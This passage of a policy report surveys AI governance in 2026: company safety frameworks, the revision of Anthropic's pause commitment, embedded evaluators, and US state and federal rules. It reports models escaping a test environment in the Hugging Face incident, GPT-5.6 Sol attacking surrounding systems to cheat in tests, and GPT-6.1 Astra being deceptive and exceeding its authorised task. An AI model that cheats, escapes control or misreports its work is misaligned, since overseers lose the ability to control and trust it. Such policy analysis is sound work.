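The wording of the commitments made scoring difficult. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions before they discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people choosing yes or no at random with equal odds would agree about half the time. The broad ranking of companies is probably reliable, but a difference of one or two points between companies means little.

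The 92% for marking content falls to an average of 83.9% among the eight companies that make audio or image models, which is still the best result for any commitment. But the indicators record only whether a company has a mark, so a company could get a full score for an audio watermark that disappears when somebody speeds up the recording. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested whether marks survive such changes, using five samples each of audio, images and video. After changes such as added noise or a different playback speed, their detector found the mark in only one of ten audio clips, but in all ten images and nine of ten videos. The samples are few, and the tools were not always the ones in companies' products.

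### Private risk tiers

In a company's safety framework, a model moves up a tier when it crosses a capability threshold, regardless of the purpose it is sold for.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

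Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for four kinds of capability. The first covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers help with new ones that could be far worse than past catastrophes. The third covers models that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that the models could commit sabotage with lasting consequences. The fourth covers automated research, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

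The company itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment and on what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The assessment needs their approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already create.

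Deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold can be difficult even for a company that wants to get it right. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not establish that the risk is high. Laboratory trials have also given ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time the trials end. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

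A company can also adjust the rules it applies to itself. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It considered the danger minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard so it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published both changes, and a regulator might have accepted them, but no one outside the company had to agree.

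Some laws now require developers to publish such a framework, and companies may keep the legal document separate from their own. OpenAI (2026) issued one in May for California and the EU but still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own decisions. It can therefore revise its internal tiers without necessarily changing what it has told regulators.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains this unconditional promise.

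Two narrower promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. But if a close competitor has weak safeguards, or Anthropic cannot tell how good they are, neither promise requires it to wait. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this was already true and does not commit it to pausing.

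Anthropic said it made the change because the thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the highest levels would need. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

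The new policy does less to limit the risks Anthropic takes, but it requires the company to tell the public more about them. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and have a third party check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an opinion.

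The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. It is more accurate to say that the company withdrew a promise before it became hard to keep, since it had always described the policy as open to revision and made the change before reaching the higher levels. For anyone who had relied on the promise, though, the result is much the same.

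The revision also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. Signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds, regardless of what competitors do. But the commitments also allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did in detail. Anthropic probably followed the Seoul procedure while weakening the most important promise.

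### The models that OpenAI delayed and shelved

OpenAI's conduct later that year is the best evidence that a voluntary framework can restrain a company. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training for two weeks to better isolate and monitor its systems. In early August, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

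Less than two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It was rewriting its safety rules at the same time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue without slowing down. Two companies with private frameworks can respond quite differently to similar dangers, and nobody is responsible for deciding which of them is right.

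On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, a first for its models. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. As part of its evidence, it reported tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The models faced very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

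The Critical rating led to precautions and a delay of several weeks, but not to a lasting stop. The large training run had restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced the rating. Restarting may have been reasonable, but OpenAI wanted to sell the model, and it had also defined the threshold, run most of the tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what its users had asked without checking back with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala,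 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one on staying within its authorised task and one on reporting what it had done.

These faults would make an agent dangerous in ordinary use. A refund agent that exceeds its limit and then misreports the payment would defeat most of the controls a shop could set up. Shelving the model must have been expensive, and OpenAI could have lowered its standard instead. The decision is hard to dismiss as public relations, especially since the company confirmed it only after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story.

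### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Most of this record comes from the companies themselves. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could make some of their claims easier to check.

Outside testers used to examine models mainly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot assess by examining the finished model. Apollo does this kind of evaluation, so it stands to benefit from the conclusion, but the summer's incidents support its argument.

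Anthropic set out its terms in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. In November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

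The individual agreements are fairly short. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them during training, testing or internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

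NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but welcomes it because it is voluntary and the evaluators are credible. A company that has made several overlapping commitments can cite the one its conduct fits best. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

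OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This term is especially useful because, if Apollo reports that it found no sabotage, readers will be able to learn whether it looked everywhere or only where OpenAI let it look.

### Whether the promises changed anything

Companies that kept their voluntary commitments might have done the same things without them. All 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues reported their models' capabilities, but a company that sells a model already wants customers to know what it can do. Anthropic published its safety framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments cannot have caused it to do so.

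The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. They have no scores from before the commitments or for companies that never signed, so here too they cannot separate the effect of the commitments from what the companies were already doing.

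Some evidence suggests that the promises had an effect. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons. The company is in a position to know, though it also has an incentive to say its policy worked. The Seoul deadline probably led some companies to write frameworks, since only a few had one before the summit.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to attribute to its safety framework. It came two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, when the EU's AI Office had just begun to use its powers and investors expected the company to go public. A release that went badly could have been very costly, so OpenAI might have shelved the model even without a framework.

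The public record is also incomplete, because a company can quietly abandon a dangerous model to keep its promise, or quietly lower a threshold, and get neither credit nor blame. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for example six months after making a commitment, what they did to meet it and what they would not have done otherwise. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's earlier plans could check the report.

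## United States laws and bills on high-risk uses and frontier developers

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so most of its binding AI rules come from the states. Colorado chose to regulate systems that help make important decisions about people, much as the EU does in Annex III. California and New York instead regulate the developers of the most capable models, regardless of how the models are used. California's law requires the largest of these developers to have a safety framework, which companies used to write voluntarily.

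### Colorado's law on decisions about people

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI. It covered AI used in important decisions about people's access to jobs, health care, education and housing, as the privacy group EPIC explains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). An employer using an agent to score CVs would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (unlawful unequal treatment caused by the system).

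None of this took effect. The legislature moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). It is due to apply from 1 January 2027.

Colorado's new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision, and it has no "high-risk" category. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift from impact assessments to rights for affected people, who can get an explanation after a bad outcome, correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review. The law also voids contract clauses that would make another firm pay for a company's own discriminatory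 use of these tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

Most of the protection now comes after the decision. A rejected applicant can learn that the agent misread her degree and have someone correct the error, but her own case won't show her whether it rejects women more often than men, since that takes data on many applicants. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but someone has to collect the evidence.

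Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, reports that observers saw the retreat as a response to industry complaints and to a federal order against "onerous" state AI laws. Polis had also expressed reservations when signing the original law, attempts to amend it failed in 2025, and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Because so many pressures contributed to the retreat and no company ever had to comply, Colorado's experience gives little indication of whether its high-risk class would have worked. The replacement may also start late because xAI's case is still pending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

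### California and New York regulate the developer

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, but not the computation the model uses to answer. Every developer of such a model has some duties, but the heaviest fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

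New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026. The original covered models that had cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version replaces much of the original text with California's, including the definition of a covered model.

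The original bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version omits that prohibition, so neither state directly limits which models a company may release.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
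| Heaviest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Main authority | Attorney General, with incident reports going to the Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

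The agreement Hochul announced in December 2025 allowed fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Even so, these fines are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of annual revenue, while the EU can fine the same company up to 3%. A company could easily afford to ignore the law and pay the fine, although a public lawsuit by a state might cost it more in lost customers.

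New York may turn out to have the stronger regulator. Its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, has broad powers to write detailed rules and enforce the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could, for example, specify what an incident report must contain without waiting for the legislature.

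### How a safety framework becomes a legal duty

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and uses outside reviewers. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with its reasons for the change.

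Other duties make the framework easier to check. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations. These employees may be the only people who know that the company skipped a test.

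If a developer's framework promises that an outside team will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and the developer skips the test to meet a launch date, California's Attorney General can now sue. The White House commitments carried no penalty for this. But if the framework promises outside tests only "where appropriate", the Attorney General has very little to enforce.

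The company therefore still decides most of the substance. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It does not specify how likely such an incident has to be before the company must stop, and it does not require an outside evaluator or official approval. If a company's legal framework contained a promise to pause, like the one Anthropic withdrew in February 2026, SB 53 would let the company remove that promise as long as it published its reasons.

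A developer can also keep an internal framework separate from the legal one, as OpenAI does, and put its firmer promises there. Making companies liable for what they write predictably encourages this, along with cautious wording in the legal document. The duty still has some value, because a company must at least choose some procedures and follow them.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, would go further than the state laws. Developers would have to publish regular reports on their overall risks and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

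### Duties that reach agents

None of these laws has a separate class for agents, but several of their duties apply to agents anyway.

Coverage under Colorado's new law depends on whether a tool materially influences a consequential decision, so an agent that shortlists job applicants would normally be covered, however much autonomy it has. This focus on use could help with general assistants. If an employer's email assistant rejects three applicants while clearing an inbox, their claim would not have to depend on whether the provider intended the assistant for recruitment. The employer would still need good logs to explain the decision to them.

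SB 53 specifically addresses autonomous systems. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will evade the control of its developer or user, or that, without meaningful human oversight, it will carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

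These duties address inappropriate development more directly than the EU's AI Act does. A model counts as a frontier model if the computing power used to train it exceeds a threshold, whether or not anyone sells the model. If OpenAI's internal prototype was above that threshold when it broke into Hugging Face, SB 53 covered it, and California would not have to establish whether the model was on the market.

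OpenAI might still not have had to report the break-in. A critical safety incident requires death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The deception category excludes tests designed to provoke deception. That exclusion might not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI when they escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. The EU code's five-day rule fits the case much better.

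The California and New York laws change little for most business agents. A shop that runs a refund agent on a frontier model has no duties under either law, even if the agent can withdraw all the money in the shop's bank account. The model's developer does have duties, but they concern catastrophes, which do not include a wrong refund.

### When a published promise can count as deception

Companies can also face legal action over safety promises that no AI law required them to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

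For example, a company might advertise that its shopping agent always asks before it pays. If the company knows that the agent often skips this step, it has misled customers who chose the agent for that reason, and the FTC can bring a case. The same reasoning could apply to a published safety framework, although the agency would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, many of whom have never read the framework.

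The FTC has long used this power against companies that break their own privacy promises. In 2012 it finalised an order against Facebook for misleading users about privacy, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. This method can be slow, since the heavy penalty came only after Facebook had broken both its original promises and the order.

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC could use these documents to compare what each company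 told its customers with what the company's staff knew. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The inquiry had apparently not led to charges by early December. On 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

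A company can protect itself from deception law by promising less. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework. The FTC's power over unfair practices does not depend on a promise, but it requires substantial harm to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A break-in during a test might qualify if it exposed customers' data. The FTC would find it harder to use this power against a dangerous test that harmed nobody.

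Enforcement also depends on the FTC's priorities. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and Anthropic has told investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny. In October the task force announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents, but Congress has not passed a law requiring this.

### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

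AI companies have increasingly asked for binding rules. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and on 30 November he outlined a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

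Amodei's proposed law would require developers to assess their models' risks, have outsiders test and audit the models, and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a training run or a release. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, a developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

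The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. It would give testers time to find a fault, such as a tendency to deceive, before the model writes code or runs experiments for its successor. The wait would regulate what research agents do inside a company, where most other rules are weak. It would also be difficult to enforce from outside, because using a model to fix an ordinary bug looks much like using it to improve the next model. The wait would therefore need Amodei's embedded evaluators.

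Anthropic has voluntarily begun to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants for everyone, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it could lengthen. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone may therefore lose its lead, which helps explain why he wants a law that would delay its American rivals too.

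David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that large companies, especially those that sell a single family of models, can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

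The strength of this objection depends mostly on whom the law would cover. If it used California's revenue threshold, the heaviest duties and their costs would fall on companies like Anthropic rather than on a start-up that customised a model for hospitals. Sacks's point would be much stronger if every modified model needed its own audit. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting small developers therefore answers Sacks's objection but leaves the danger from such models largely unregulated.

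Other companies support regulation in broader terms. On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI business, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Supporting a law that does not exist yet is easy for a company, so a better test will be whether they still support a bill once it contains specific dates and penalties.

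### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. In 2025 some members proposed blocking state AI laws for several years without setting federal standards in their place, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan.

President Trump then tried to weaken the state laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also threatens to withhold some federal funding. The order cannot itself repeal a state law, so it works through lawsuits and pressure. EPIC has since opposed each of these federal moves, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according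 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The most developed attempt in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

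The California and New York laws would be the most exposed to preemption because they regulate developers. Colorado's law deals mainly with how companies use AI, so more of it might survive. In return, the largest companies would face regular audits, which neither California nor New York requires. That trade could improve safety if the auditors were independent and had enough access, but states could not respond to new dangers from AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

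Anthropic's position on preemption seems to have shifted. In June it wanted "surgical" preemption, with a federal law replacing state rules only on the specific safety functions it covered. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also wants to keep existing liability law, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit just by showing that it had complied with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points, but sees room for a single national rule on matters such as deepfakes and child safety.

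Lawmakers have also discussed a "kill switch" bill, which would require companies to be able to shut down dangerous AI tools. VandeHei and Allen reported on 2 December that no new federal law had followed the companies' appeals. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though they do not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The New York and Colorado laws are due to take effect on 1 January.

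## Three agents classified under each scheme

The same agent can trigger heavy duties in one jurisdiction and none in another, because lawmakers and researchers classify agents by different criteria. Three invented agents illustrate the differences.

- The hiring agent screens job applications for a retail chain, rejects the weaker candidates and emails them the result. It handles nothing else. Nobody approves its decisions, but a personnel manager can read its log and switch it off.
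- The assistant runs on a leading general-purpose model and works for an office employee. It can read and send her email, open her files and pay with a company card, and it asks her before any payment above €50. Its provider's terms forbid high-risk uses, but its advertising promises help with "any office task".
- The coding model is a general-purpose model that its developer trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and then specialised in software. The developer earns more than $500 million a year and has not decided whether to release the model. For now the model works through security exercises overnight, unsupervised, in an isolated test environment.

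"Open" marks a class that the texts do not settle, and "probably" marks a judgement that another assessor could dispute.

| Scheme | Hiring agent | Assistant | Coding model | Section that explains the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk from December 2027: intended purpose | Open: high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes such uses | Open: above the compute threshold, but not on the market | *How the EU AI Act classifies agents by intended purpose*; *The 2026 testing incidents and the EU's rules for general-purpose models* |
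| China's Opinions | Open: hiring is in neither group | Probably lower-risk: office work | Open: no field of use yet | *China's 2026 policy on AI agents* |
| Singapore's framework | No tiers; main factors are personal data and rejections that nobody can recall | No tiers; main factors are wide access and payments | Open: the advice is for firms that deploy agents | *Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents* |
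| Five autonomy levels | Level 5: nobody approves its decisions | Level 4: the user approves larger payments | Level 5 during the tests: nobody approves its steps | *Levels of autonomy, from cars to AI agents* |
| Future of Life Institute | Open: RT1 or RT2, depending on whether it matches expert recruiters | Probably RT3: strong in all three properties | Probably RT3: strong in all three properties | *Proposals that combine several properties into one risk class* |
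| California (SB 53) | No class for the agent: its use does not matter | No class for the agent, though its model may be covered | Frontier model: training compute | *United States laws and bills on high-risk uses and frontier developers* |

### Why the answers differ

The hiring agent is clearly high-risk under EU law, but SB 53 creates no duties for it. Even if the two legislatures agreed on every fact about the agent, they would treat it differently because they chose to regulate different harms. EU lawmakers wanted to protect people's access to work, while SB 53 deals with catastrophes, which don't include unfair rejections. The Future of Life Institute worries mostly about systems that escape human control, so it places an agent that can only process applications in a fairly low tier.

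The hiring agent would still be in the EU's high-risk class if its provider gave it simpler rules. The European Commission's hiring examples include an automated eyesight test for would-be pilots. The test only compares measurements with fixed thresholds, but it is high-risk because the result decides who is eligible.

If the retail chain required a recruiter to approve every rejection, the agent would drop from Level 5 to Level 4 on the autonomy scale, and its autonomy might no longer count as strong under the institute's tiers. Its EU class would stay the same, because human approval does not change what the agent is for. Keeping the class the same treats careful and careless employers alike, but it also protects applicants from a recruiter who approves rejections without reading them.

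The assistant's EU class depends on how the provider describes it. DLA Piper (2026) thinks the Commission's draft guidelines may make it hard for providers to exclude high-risk uses, since many advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or decisions by public bodies. Two identical assistants could therefore be in different classes because one provider's marketing is more careful about high-risk uses. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, so the requirements may still change.

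China's policy probably puts the assistant in the lower-risk group. The Opinions, in the translation by Geopolitechs, encourage agents for online shopping, bill payment and office work, which suggests that officials see an assistant that makes payments as an ordinary consumer product. The hiring agent is harder to place because the Opinions also encourage agents for employment services, skills training and labour arbitration, but do not say whether a private employer's recruitment is sensitive.

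The coding model's class depends on whether a scheme applies before release. Its training used 30 times the EU's compute threshold, but it is disputed whether the EU's duties cover a model that hasn't been put on the market. California's threshold applies whether or not a model is sold. Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, the developer would have needed official approval before training began. Singapore's framework and China's two groups do little to classify this model, because both start from the setting where an agent is used.

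The autonomy scale puts the coding model and the hiring agent on the same level because both work unsupervised, but their risks differ. The coding model might break out of its test environment, and the hiring agent might reject a good applicant for a cashier job.

### A higher payment limit

The employee's company has raised the amount the assistant can pay without approval from €50 to €5,000, so the largest mistake it can make on its own is now a hundred times larger.

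The assistant's class stays the same under the EU, California and Future of Life Institute schemes, because none of them depends on a payment limit. If the assistant is high-risk in the EU, its provider must match human oversight to the risk, which should include sensible limits on payments. If it is not high-risk, the AI Act contains no comparable duty.

The assistant also stays at Level 4 on the autonomy scale, because the employee still approves the largest payments. An autonomy certificate of the kind Feng and colleagues propose might lapse, though, if the issuer had included the payment limit in the agent's specifications. China's Opinions require the agent to stay within the user's authorisation, but set no amount above which the user must approve each payment. A regulator could treat the higher limit as a greater "potential impact" and supervise the assistant more strictly, but the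 policy doesn't require this.

Singapore's framework addresses the change most directly. IMDA distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", which includes the transactions it can carry out and depends on its tools and permissions. A company following the framework should therefore reassess the assistant. IMDA also describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues' scale. At one, a person approves significant steps, such as making a payment. At a less supervised one, a person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. The assistant is at the less supervised degree whether its limit is €50 or €5,000, so even under this framework the company has to distinguish the two limits itself, and no authority checks whether it does.

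Lawmakers could close this gap fairly easily for permissions to spend money, because they can write an amount into a rule and an inspector can check it in the agent's settings. Permissions for email and files are harder to limit this way. An assistant allowed to send only one message a day can still send a confidential contract to a competitor.

### No agreed level of acceptable risk

All these schemes take a risk-based approach to regulation, which is much older than AI agents. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces the approach's popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when many people thought excessive rules were holding back industry. Supporters of this approach argue that regulators have too little time and money to supervise everyone equally, so they should concentrate on the worst dangers and leave harmless activities alone.

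Classifying by risk works best where someone can measure the danger. Fry gives the example of meat safety in the EU, where inspectors can test for bacteria such as salmonella. There is no comparable test for the hiring agent. Fry argues that the EU's classes imply a probability of harm that nobody has calculated, so lawmakers are describing uncertainty as risk. For some AI systems, Fry adds, nobody can calculate that probability because too little is known about what they will do in practice.

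Lawmakers can answer that a class does not need a calculated probability. They may decide that someone's chance of a job deserves more protection than a meeting-room booking. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it is open to Fry's other objection, that such decisions tend to reflect the interests of people who already have influence. This objection seems weaker for a list that an elected parliament has debated than for Singapore's framework, which lets the company using the agent decide which risks to tolerate.

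A ranking of priorities also does not establish when an agent is safe enough to sell. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds no numerical definition of acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology or the Council of Europe's AI convention. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour. The provider of the hiring agent must reduce the risk of wrongful rejections, but no rule specifies whether a risk of one in 100 or one in 10,000 is acceptable.

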